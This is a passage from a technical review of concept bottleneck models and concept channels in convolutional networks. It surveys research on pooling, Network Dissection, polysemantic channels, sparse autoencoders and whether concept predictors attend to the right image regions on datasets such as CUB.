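*Viraliency* (2017) describes a compromise that averages only the $N$ highest cells. Setting $N=1$ gives the maximum, and including every cell gives the ordinary mean. The drawback is having to choose $N$, since a value that suits "red leg" would probably be too small for "brown all over".

**A nonlinearity before the average** also breaks the equality, because it lets the score depend on whether two features occur in the same place. Suppose a grid has two cells, and one feature marks anything red while another marks any leg. Both features are 1 in the same cell for a bird with a red leg, but they are 1 in different cells for a bird with a red wing and a brown leg.

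| How the model computes the score | Red leg | Red wing, brown leg |
|---|---|---|
| Average each feature, then add | 1 | 1 |
| Add the features, then average | 1 | 1 |
| Take the maximum of each feature, then add | 2 | 2 |
| Add the features, then take the maximum | 2 | 1 |
| Add the features, subtract 1, apply a ReLU, then average | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the last two rules can distinguish the birds. Both need the features to be combined at each cell before pooling, which is a reason to prefer a channel. It is unclear how much this matters in a deep network, because the earlier layers have many nonlinearities and may already contain a feature for red legs. A sigmoid applied to the score after averaging makes no difference, since both layouts can have it. In the PyTorch code, Inception's convolutional blocks end in a ReLU, so a concept layer built from one would be an exception to the proof.

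A concept channel can also be compared with a concept neuron that reads flattened features instead of pooled ones. If each concept neuron receives every cell separately, the layer has about 14.7 million weights, and it can learn that red near the bottom of the photograph counts for more than red near the top. Lin and colleagues observed that global average pooling is a linear layer on the flattened grid, with fixed weights. A linear concept channel is therefore a special case of the flattened neuron, in which the weights for a feature are the same at every cell. This constraint is useful. Zhou and colleagues say that networks that use fully connected layers for classification lose their ability to localize, and they removed those layers from AlexNet and VGG.

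A loss on the map is the only one of these changes that can use information about where the leg is. In the first of the two tables, only this loss distinguishes a peak on the leg from an equally sharp peak elsewhere. But it doesn't require a concept-channel layout. One can also compute the map $\sum_d w_d z_d(p)$ for a concept neuron that averages first and apply the loss to it, which makes the two models identical again. Yan and colleagues use 1 by 1 filters and plain averaging, and their ablations link the improvement in localization to the region losses.

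### Whether the grid holds more spatial information

A concept channel retains spatial information that a concept neuron's single score discards, but it adds no information to the network. Both models contain the same 8 by 8 grid of 2,048 features just before the concept layer. The concept map is calculated from that grid, so it can't contain anything about location that the grid lacks. The channel layout only makes one map easier to find.

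The map's arrangement is also less informative than it looks, because each cell in the last grid of Inception-v3 can depend on the whole photograph. A peak over the leg could therefore come from the bird's head. Yan and colleagues recognise this problem and, in addition to using their map loss, alter the labelled region in training images and penalise the model if the concept score doesn't drop.

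Average pooling removes less information about position than people usually assume. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) tested this by placing a small CIFAR-10 picture in one cell of an otherwise black grid and training a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The last layer had one channel per location, followed only by global average pooling. This is the same layout as concept channels, with locations such as "top left" as the concepts. The network identified the correct cell 100% of the time on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7.

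The network does this by encoding position in which channels are active. A channel's mean can't show where its high values were, but the channel can learn to respond only to objects near the top left. This requires the earlier layers to have some information about position in the image. Earlier research cited by Islam and colleagues found that the zeros added around the image are an important source of this information. They can't be the only source, because accuracy was still 100% when the padding repeated or mirrored the edge pixels.

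As a control, Islam and colleagues trained a network that randomly shuffles the averaged channels before a final linear layer. The table shows the results with zero padding.

| Task | 3 by 3 | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, in order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Location, shuffled | 78.8% | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Object, in order | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Object, shuffled | 73.6% | 72.2% | 69.9% |

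They conclude that position depends on the order of the channels but object identity largely doesn't. The claim about object identity is doubtful. After a random shuffle, the linear layer can't distinguish the channels, so it can use little more than their total. A single total can separate a few categories much better than many. The object task always has 10 categories, while the location task has 9, 25 or 49. With 9 locations, the shuffled network did slightly better on location than on objects, so much of the apparent difference between the tasks may come from the number of categories.

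The main finding doesn't depend on the shuffle, and it extends to networks not trained to predict position. Islam and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, added a 1 by 1 convolution followed by averaging, and trained only that new layer. The layer could recover the location of the small picture. By the proof above, it is equivalent to linear units on averaged features, so the averaged features must have contained the position information.

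They found signs of the same effect in ordinary street photographs. They flipped each photograph from left to right and ranked the 2,048 channels of a pixel-labeling network by how much their averages changed. Switching off the 100 most sensitive channels lowered the network's average IoU from 74.0% to 71.9%, while switching off 100 random channels lowered it to 73.4%. With 500 channels switched off, it fell to 64.7% for the most sensitive and 70.5% for random ones. Flipping a photograph also reverses the shapes in it, which could change the averages even if position played no role. They corrected for this by flipping the filters as well, and found a similar pattern.

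A concept neuron on averaged features and a concept channel can therefore both use position, though not necessarily well. If most birds in the training photographs stand upright near the middle of the frame, a "red leg" score could come to depend partly on red appearing low in the picture, and both layouts would learn this from the same features.

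## The objection that one concept does not fit in one channel

One objection to concept channels is that a network spreads each concept over many channels and uses each channel for several concepts, so reserving one channel for "red leg" goes against the way networks store information. An early hint of this came from GoogLeNet, where many channels respond to floppy ears. Researchers have since tested the idea more systematically by matching channels to labelled regions and by combining, deleting and splitting channels.

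### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated every channel as a possible detector and measured how well it outlined each of 1,197 labelled concepts. Their dataset, Broden, covers scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The method requires no training:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the grid of channel $k$.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the channel's values exceed, counting every cell in every picture.
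3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring cells.
4. Mark the pixels that reach the threshold. For picture $x$ they form the region $M_k(x)$.
5. Compare these regions with the labelled regions $L_c(x)$ for concept $c$, adding up the pixels over all pictures before dividing:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

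The sums include only pictures with at least one label of the same kind as $c$, for example a part label if $c$ is a part. A channel counts as a detector for $c$ if its score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring one. They then rate a layer by the number of different concepts its channels match.

For example, take three pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The strongest 0.5% of a channel's values cover about 150 of the 30,000 pixels. Suppose they compare with the label "leg" as follows:

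| Picture | Channel's region | Labelled leg | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 80 | 320 |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 250 |
| 3 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 150 | 750 | 80 | 820 |

The score is 80/820, or about 0.098, so the channel counts as a leg detector even though it detected the leg in only one picture. The highest possible score here is 0.2, because the channel's 150 strongest pixels can cover at most a fifth of the 750 leg pixels. An overlap of 35 pixels would be enough to pass, which would leave the other 115 on something else. A channel can therefore match one concept while responding to several, and keeping only the best label hides the others.

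The labels are still meaningful to people. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, human raters found the automatic label descriptive for 71% of the channels they could interpret, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues also asked whether individual channels match concepts more often than arbitrary weighted sums of channels do. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 values at each cell, making each new channel a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by first applying $Q^T$, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

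Rotation reduced the number of different concepts matched by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This is good evidence for the channel view, because it means ordinary training lines up some concepts with single channels even without concept labels. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), came to the same conclusion.

However, the experiment compares channels with random directions. A channel can easily beat a random mixture of channels and still be a worse detector than a well-chosen mixture.

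The alignment also depends on how the network is built and trained. Adding batch normalisation reduced the number of matched concepts, possibly because it lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training. Bau and colleagues also tripled the last layer to 768 channels and added global average pooling after it. The wider layer matched many more concepts, though accuracy fell by 0.5 points. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few. Concepts may be crowded in a narrow layer, or the task may need only a limited number of them.

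### Single filters against weighted combinations

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made the comparison that the rotation experiment leaves out. They took a trained AlexNet and, for each Broden concept, compared the best single filter with a learned combination of all the filters in a layer. To outline a concept, the combination predicts for each position:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf 1[A^k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

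The bracket is 1 where channel $k$ exceeds its 0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A second combination, which predicts whether the concept is in the picture at all, uses the mean of each channel:

$$f(x;w,b)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac1{HW}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}(x)\Big)$$

The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter on held-out pictures.

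| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining (682 concepts) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting presence (1,189 concepts) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions look like training failures. Of the 133 layer 5 concepts whose presence the combination was worse at detecting, 103 had at most 20 positive training pictures. Very small objects also caused trouble in outlining.

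A concept didn't usually need the whole layer. In layer 5, which has 256 filters, outlining worked best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether a concept was present took more filters, and for most kinds of concept performance levelled off at around 50. "Red leg" combines a part with a colour, so it might need more filters than "leg" does.

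Fong and Vedaldi also found that single filters often missed their concept completely. For "dog" and "train", the best filter had no overlap with the label in many pictures, typically because none of its values reached the threshold. Network Dissection adds up pixels over the whole dataset, which hides these misses.

Some filters also served many concepts. In layer 1, around 15% of the filters were each the best choice for outlining at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable, since there were 10.7 concepts for every filter in that layer. In layer 5, one filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which is arguably a single concept missing from the labels.

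These results are evidence against choosing an existing channel and naming it "red leg", but much weaker evidence against training a new channel to represent the concept. The formula for detecting presence is a concept neuron on averaged features. Swapping the order of the sums turns it into a 1 by 1 filter followed by global average pooling, so Fong and Vedaldi's combination is itself a concept channel, apart from how it was trained. The filters in the Concept-Channels Bottleneck Model also combine all the channels below them.

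Part of the objection remains, because a combined channel may respond to more than its own concept. In layer 5, the outlining weights for "dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, so two channels built from them would probably respond to many of the same pictures.

### Do networks need selective channels?

Other researchers have deleted channels to see how much a network depends on them. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set one channel at a time to zero and compared the damage with the channel's selectivity for a single class, using the same selectivity index that Leavitt and Morcos later built into a training loss. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, so deleting the more selective channels tended to do less harm. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and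 later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective channels may even be harmful.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage done by deleting a channel. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, deleting a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 changes the average by 0.06 points. For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, deleting the channel lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and a channel's selectivity predicted this kind of damage well. Deleting random directions hurt individual classes less than deleting channels did.

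A single channel can matter a great deal to a particular class, though most classes depend on several. Deleting the five most important channels for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40.

Leavitt and Morcos point out that deletion can mislead, because removing one channel has little effect if several do the same job. Deletion also cannot show whether the network had to learn selective channels, so they added a selectivity term to the loss. On CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of around 2 points. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity does matter for learning in the first epochs.

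Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether selectivity had merely moved from single channels into combinations of channels. They searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell in most of the network, but hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Designers usually attach concept channels near the end of a network, so a new filter there might still learn a selective combination.

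All of this research measures selectivity for classes, which is a poor guide to concepts. Suppose a channel outputs 1 for every bird with a certain concept and 0 for every other bird, and that 100 of 200 equally common species have the concept. The channel detects its concept perfectly, but its selectivity index is only about 0.34, because the highest class mean is 1 and the mean for the other classes is 99/199. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not test selectivity for features.

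### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

A polysemantic channel responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which a network overlaps concepts to represent more of them than it has channels. The overlap does the least harm when the concepts rarely appear together.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the previous layer to find such channels. If a channel responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, different earlier features probably activate it in each case. They look for a channel $c$ that matters to two classes, and for each class $t$ they average the contribution of every earlier channel $i$:

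$$R_i(c,t)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x\in X_t}\sum_p z_i(p)\,\frac{\partial\sum_q A^c(q)}{\partial z_i(p)}$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training pictures in class $t$, $z_i(p)$ is the value of the earlier channel at cell $p$, and $A^c$ is the grid of the channel being tested. Hesse and colleagues count the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two classes' lists of contributions is below 0.5.

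They then replace it with three channels, each starting with the original incoming weights. From the first they delete the connections that mainly serve the second concept, and from the second those that mainly serve the first. Connections that serve neither in particular now appear twice, so a third, residual channel keeps only those and the network subtracts it. In this made-up example, the three inputs are line segments, florets and brightness, with values of (2, 0, 1) for a clock and (0, 2, 1) for a cauliflower:

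| Channel | Incoming weights | Clock | Cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 3, 1) | 5 | 7 |
| New channel 1 | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| New channel 2 | (0, 3, 1) | 1 | 7 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

For both pictures, adding the new channels and subtracting the residual gives the original value, so the network's output doesn't change.

Hesse and colleagues applied this to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One channel responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. They measured the new channels' activations relative to the original channel and averaged them over all the polysemantic channels they found. The first new channel's activation was 114% for its own concept and −21% for the other, and the second's was 125% and −9%. The residual was close to zero.

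The split works for pairs of classes like these, but Hesse and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and the method needs class labels. It also seems poorly suited to separating concepts that appear in the same pictures, which is the mixture that matters most for concept channels. In Wickramanayake and colleagues' bird data, "red leg" and "white patch" usually occurred together, so averaging contributions by class would mix the two.

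A successor, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for labels. It collects the positions where a unit is most active and calculates what each earlier unit contributed at each position. It groups positions with similar contributions, creates a subunit for each group, and divides the original weights so that the subunits add up exactly to the original unit. Because it compares individual positions instead of class averages, it could in principle separate a leg from a patch elsewhere in the same picture.

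They tested it mainly on DINOv2, a transformer, although the method also covers 1 by 1 convolutions. For one measure, they picked the single concept that best explained a unit, used it to predict the unit's activation on new pictures, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual activation. Splitting units into subunits raised the average correlation from 0.10 to 0.34 without changing classification accuracy. This is a large improvement, but one concept still leaves most of a typical subunit's behaviour unexplained. Some of the shortfall may come from the vision-language model that estimated how strongly each concept was present.

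Another approach is to leave mixed channels as they are and describe them better. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) gives each filter in a small network a set of weights over many concepts. But the weights come from a softmax and always add up to 1, so even a filter that detects none of the listed concepts gets a description.

### Sparse autoencoders on convolutional features

Sparse autoencoders replace the original channels with a larger set of learned directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the early layers of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. The autoencoder takes the vector $v$ of channel values at one cell and approximates it as:

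$$v\approx b+\sum_i f_i(v)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the learned direction of a feature, and $f_i(v)$ is the strength of that feature. Training penalises the approximation error and the sum of the strengths, so that only a few features are active at once.

Suppose a layer has two channels but represents three curve orientations, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (1.42, 1.42) could come from the first two features at strength 1.42 each, or from the third alone at strength 2. The penalty on the sum of strengths favours the second explanation, because its sum is 2 instead of 2.84. In the original layer, each channel would respond to two orientations, and the third orientation would have no channel of its own.

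Gorton found this kind of gap in the real network. Earlier researchers had catalogued its curve-detecting channels, but when Gorton tested these with artificial curves, none responded to certain orientations. The autoencoder recovered features for several of the missing orientations. It also split a channel that responded to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into one feature for each orientation and a weaker feature that responded to both. A stronger penalty shrank the feature that responded to both and strengthened the other two, which suggests the shared feature was partly a flaw in the autoencoder.

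Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have run a systematic test. Later experiments with autoencoders covering a whole layer showed that many features were spread across the layer's branches, which use filters of different sizes. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examined the later layers with a version of the method that leaves fewer features permanently inactive.

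A sparse feature has a strength at every cell, so it has its own map and behaves much like a new channel. Like Net2Vec's results, this is evidence against fitting one concept in each of the original channels, but it is little evidence against having one channel per concept in a wider layer. But the designer doesn't choose which features an autoencoder learns, so there may not be one for "red leg".

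### Whether training can make a channel purer

Supporters of concept channels can reply that these studies describe ordinary networks. Nobody trained any channel in AlexNet to represent legs, so it isn't surprising that none does so exclusively. Methods such as concept whitening and the interpretable CNN have changed what channels respond to. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) likewise describes a convolutional network that learns sparse features during its main training, rather than from an autoencoder fitted afterwards.

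This reply is largely right, but it shows only that purity is possible. An image-level concept loss rewards a channel for predicting its label, and any reliable companion of the concept helps with that. Suppose that, out of 100 birds, 9 have both a red leg and a white patch, and that three channels are on or off as follows:

| Birds | Number | Leg channel | Patch channel | Either-one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
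| Red leg and white patch | 9 | on | on | on |
| Red leg only | 1 | on | off | on |
| White patch only | 1 | off | on | on |
| Neither | 89 | off | off | off |
| Accuracy for "red leg" | | 100% | 98% | 99% |

A channel that ignores legs completely is right 98% of the time. The three channels differ only on the two birds in the middle rows, so a test of purity needs many such birds and should report results for them separately. More generally, the test should check whether the channel still changes with anything else when the assigned concept is held fixed.

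The test should also cover the channel's whole range of activation. A channel's ten strongest pictures may all show red legs while its moderate activations come from berries or red wings, so Gorton samples pictures at ten levels of activation. The test should check the concept map as well as its mean, because a white patch could raise some cells and lower others by the same amount, leaving the mean unchanged. Grouping a channel's incoming contributions, as Bağcı and colleagues do, could help find hidden mixtures, although two groups might be two views of the same leg.

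None of this shows that the network uses the channel for its supposed purpose. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about features whose most strongly activating images look alike. One could test for such use by deleting the "red leg" channel and checking whether the class predictor gets worse mainly on species that red legs help to identify.

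Klein and colleagues report none of these checks for the Concept-Channels Bottleneck Model, and the cleaned-up CUB labels would make some of them difficult. Every bird of a species has the same 112 labels, so separating red legs from white patches requires a species labelled with one and not the other. The 5,794 test photographs therefore contain at most 200 different combinations of concepts, and for some pairs of concepts very few species will have one without the other.

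## Where concept predictors look when trained on image-level labels

A network can learn to predict a concept without using the part of the image that shows it. This is especially easy with the cleaned-up CUB labels, because they are the same for every bird of a species.

### Deducing the leg from the species

Let $h(x)$ be the species that a network recognises in photograph $x$, and let $T$ be a table with one row per species and one column per concept. The concept predictor

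$$g(x)=T_{h(x)}$$

could recognise a bird from its head and then read the leg colour off the table. A real network has no explicit table, but a linear layer on top of features that identify species can compute the same thing.

Labeling each photograph separately weakens this shortcut, because two birds of the same species can then have different labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained the standard model both ways and tested each version on the kind of label it was trained on. Concept accuracy was 94.8% with species-level labels and 80.2% with per-image labels, and the AUC fell from 89% to 64%. Annotators' mistakes explain some of this drop, but probably not most of the conflict between the two kinds of label. When they kept only the annotations marked as certain, agreement with the species-level labels rose only from about 82% to 84%.

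In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the species-level label marks as absent. Furby and colleagues pointed out in 2023, for example, that male and female mallards look different but share one set of labels. The other disagreements include parts that a photograph doesn't show. CUB records which parts are visible, but Koh and colleagues used that information only when simulating human corrections, not in training. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a user study in which the researchers had to discard photographs where a relevant body part was hidden, so that participants could check the predictions by eye.

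### Covering and altering parts of the picture

If a model uses the leg to predict leg colour, changes elsewhere in the picture should make little difference. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this with three kinds of change:

- In the adversarial test, an optimiser searches for the pixels outside the concept's region that change its prediction most.
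- In the swap test, they compare the picture with another that has the same value for the concept but can differ in every other way.
- In the masking test, they black out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept.

The adversarial score for a picture $x$ with $k$ concepts is:

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x'}\,|g_j(x')-g_j(x)|$$

Here $x'$ can be any picture that matches $x$ inside the region of concept $j$. A score of 0 means pixels outside the region don't affect the prediction, and a score of 1 means they can completely reverse it.

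Raman and colleagues ran this test on artificial images with one to eight fixed positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so the shape at one position could not help predict the shape at another. They trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers, all of which reached perfect accuracy. The adversarial score was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. The seven-layer score stayed near 1 even when the researchers kept the number of weights or the receptive field constant across depths.

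These scores show that the networks are easy to fool. The masking test more directly examines where their evidence usually comes from. The next table gives the average change in a concept's prediction when its own region is covered and when an unrelated region is covered. COCO is a set of photographs of everyday scenes, and the experiments use ten of its object types. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, and the probabilistic model treats that vector as uncertain.

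| Model | Shapes (own / unrelated) | CUB (own / unrelated) | COCO (own / unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| Concept embedding | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |

The standard model passes on the artificial shapes, although the same seven-layer design had an adversarial score of 1. On CUB it clearly fails, since covering the tail affects a tail concept hardly more than covering another part does. This lack of a gap matters more than how small the CUB numbers are, because most concepts are absent from any given bird and covering a part will rarely change a prediction of "absent".

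Raman and colleagues recommend the two newer models because these have lower adversarial scores on the shapes, but the masking results don't support that recommendation for birds. On CUB, covering any part of the image barely changes either model's concept predictions, even when it is the part the concept describes. Saralajew and colleagues found a similar result when they blurred the relevant part for concepts that were present. The concept embedding model's concept score fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random place. Blurring the relevant part still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the part influenced the classification but had little effect on the concept score.

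Raman and colleagues trained models on between a quarter and all of the concept combinations in each dataset, and predictions on the swap test became more consistent as the number of combinations grew. With half the combinations, the swap score was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO. But this test can't detect the species shortcut. A model that always looks up the correct concepts in the table gives the same answer for any two pictures with the same label, so it gets a perfect score of 0.

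They also give a bound showing how well correlated concepts can stand in for each other. Suppose a model already predicts $s$ other concepts perfectly, and each is a clue to the one of interest. If each clue appears in at least a fraction $\beta$ of pictures and is wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, a predictor using only the clues can have an error of at most:

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

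With ten clues, each present in 30% of pictures and wrong 2% of the time, the predictor's error rate is 0.02 + 0.028, or about 5%, where the second term is the chance that a picture contains none of the clues. The predictor could then be 95% accurate without using any pixels from the concept's own region. The second term is correct only if the clues occur independently, which bird attributes don't. This hardly matters on CUB, because the species alone determines every label.

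### Replacing one attribute

Another way to make the shortcut fail is to show the model a bird whose attributes don't match its species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) provides 38,400 such pictures, made with an image generator. In one example, a blue jay has a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A concept bottleneck model still predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown.

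An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce a normal blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures together, one of the jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. These generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, they averaged the two pictures' noise estimates where the estimates were similar and left them unchanged where they differed. They relaxed this link as the pictures took shape and discarded the second picture at the end.

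Bader and colleagues made 500 pictures for each pairing of species and attribute, and a vision-language model checked whether the new attribute was there. They kept the 50 most convincing pictures for each pairing. Human annotators then checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes that were correct less than 90% of the time. This left 33 species and 32 attributes in 768 pairings.

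Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) used these pictures in *CBM-Bench* to test six kinds of concept bottleneck model trained on CUB. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the pictures and correctly reported the old one as absent in 50% to 61%. Alshami and colleagues call the first result worse than chance, although 50% is an odd baseline for concepts that are usually absent.

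They also say that the results are consistent with the models having memorised a list of concepts for each species. Memorisation is probably a large part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because a model that always recognised the original species and predicted the concepts on its list would score 0% on both measures. The substitution must therefore have affected many predictions, either because the models detected the change or because the synthetic birds made their predictions less reliable in general.

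### Measuring where the evidence falls

In Furby and colleagues' 2023 bird experiments, the model predicted 96.85% of concepts correctly, but the saliency peaks were on average about 100 pixels away from the correct body part in images 299 pixels wide.

The saliency peaks may be no closer to the right part than a fixed guess at the centre of the picture. If body parts were spread evenly over the picture, that guess would be off by about 114 pixels on average. Birds usually fill the middle of the frame, so it would probably be closer on real photographs.

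Alshami and colleagues used a measure that counts the whole saliency map instead of its peak. The energy pointing game gives the share of positive saliency that falls inside the concept's labelled region:

$$\mathrm{EPG}=\frac{\sum_{p} M(p)\,\max(A(p),0)}{\sum_{p}\max(A(p),0)}$$

Here $A(p)$ is the saliency at pixel $p$, and $M(p)$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. For example, suppose a leg occupies the middle and right cells of the bottom row in this 3 by 3 map:

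$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\2&3&0\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The values add up to 10, and those on the leg add up to 4, so the score is 0.4. A flat map would score 2/9, or about 0.22, because the leg covers two of the nine cells. In general, a flat map's score equals the share of the picture that the region covers.

CBM-Bench applies this to CUB and two datasets with outlined parts, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. All six models used a ResNet50 network, and Alshami and colleagues averaged the results over three training runs. They don't report a flat-map baseline, but the second column below is calculated from the average region size they list for the training pictures.

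| Dataset | Flat map | Six models, with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | about 0.12 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| PartImageNet | about 0.07 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| Pascal-Part | about 0.05 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

On Pascal-Part, the models' saliency maps score barely better than a map that highlights everything equally. The CUB scores look better, but the regions listed for CUB are outlines of whole birds. If those are the regions behind the scores, even a perfect score of 1 would show only that the evidence came from somewhere on the bird, so a "red leg" prediction based entirely on the head could still get a 1. The scores also depend on the choice of saliency method.

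Five of the six models had a concept accuracy of at least 95% on both CUB and Pascal-Part, so these poor maps come mostly from models that predict their concepts well. But the accuracy on Pascal-Part is less impressive than it sounds, because the average part appears in only about 9% of the training pictures. Always answering "absent" would be right about 91% of the time.

A poor score could come from maps that miss in a different way each time or from maps that repeatedly highlight the same wrong thing. To distinguish these cases, Alshami and colleagues measured semantic coherence. They extracted features from each picture with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and averaged them over the picture, giving more weight to areas with high saliency for the concept. They then compared these weighted averages for every pair of pictures containing the concept and took the mean cosine similarity.

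The average coherence was 0.46 to 0.52 on CUB, 0.42 to 0.45 on PartImageNet and 0.34 to 0.40 on Pascal-Part. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the maps are often too broad and may be consistently wrong, for example by covering the whole object. That fits the low energy scores. But coherence alone is weak evidence that a map highlights the right location, because a "leg color" map that always highlighted the head could score well.

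Alshami and colleagues also applied the coherence measure to five models that discover concepts without concept labels. The two that did best on the datasets with small parts both use a sparse autoencoder that learns features in nested groups, from general to specific. The researchers credit this design and, for one of the two models, the use of features taken before pooling, which keep finer spatial detail. Their explanation gives some support for preserving the grid, but they compared whole systems and did not test the same model with and without pooling. The other model, whose results they don't attribute to pre-pooling features, had the highest average coherence.

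### Correlated labels, missing locations and mixed features

A concept score might depend on the wrong region because the labels are correlated, because no label says where the concept is, or because each feature already combines distant parts of the image. Furby and colleagues' 2024 playing-card experiments help isolate the first cause. Most of the positive relevance fell on the right card both when they drew the cards at random and when they used poker hands in which some cards appeared together more often than others.

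They also made a version that resembled CUB, with only six fixed three-card hands and 11 different cards in all. Every label was correct and every labelled card was visible. The models predicted 99.99% of the concepts correctly, but for most card concepts, the relevance no longer fell mainly on the matching card. The fault can therefore occur without hidden parts or wrong labels.

The model could not have learned to tell the two of hearts from the four of hearts, because both appeared only in the straight flush. It could have learned the five of diamonds, which was the only card common to the three hands in which it appeared. Yet for the pair, the model also put relevance on the five of clubs, which appeared in no other hand. This looks like the species shortcut, in which the model recognises the whole combination from its most distinctive part and infers the rest.

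Results on real chest x-rays are less clear. Furby and colleagues trained models to detect 13 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and compared the saliency maps with radiologists' outlines. When each image had its own labels, the maps differed between findings, but even the best finding had just under 40% of its positive relevance inside the outline. When every image in a class had the same labels, the maps highlighted similar areas for all findings. These models still scored better on "lung opacity", perhaps because the area they always highlighted happened to overlap with its outlines. They were also trained on far fewer images and predicted the findings less accurately, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

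To avoid mixing distant regions, Saralajew and colleagues used BagNet, a network in which each feature depends on only a small patch of the picture, here 33 by 33 pixels. Each concept had its own grid of scores, in effect a concept channel, and the model took the highest value. A peak over the head therefore can't have come from the leg.

A linear classifier trained only on the concept scores predicted the species with 72% accuracy when the scores came from an ordinary ResNet50 with separate features for each concept. Accuracy was 43%, 32% and 16% when the scores came from patches of 33, 17 and 9 pixels. Much of the species information in ordinary concept scores therefore seems to come from combining distant regions, although changing the network may have had other effects too. Very small patches also can't show a whole shape or pattern, and concept accuracy fell from 95.8% with ResNet50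 to 90.4% with 33-pixel patches and 76.2% with 9-pixel ones.

They then checked where the 33-pixel model's concept maps peaked. They counted a peak as correct if it was no farther from the annotated part than 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. They included only photographs in which the part was visible and the model had correctly detected the concept.

| Training labels | Head concepts | Body concepts |
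|---|---|---|
| Same for the whole species | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Separate for each photograph | 0.59 | 0.46 |

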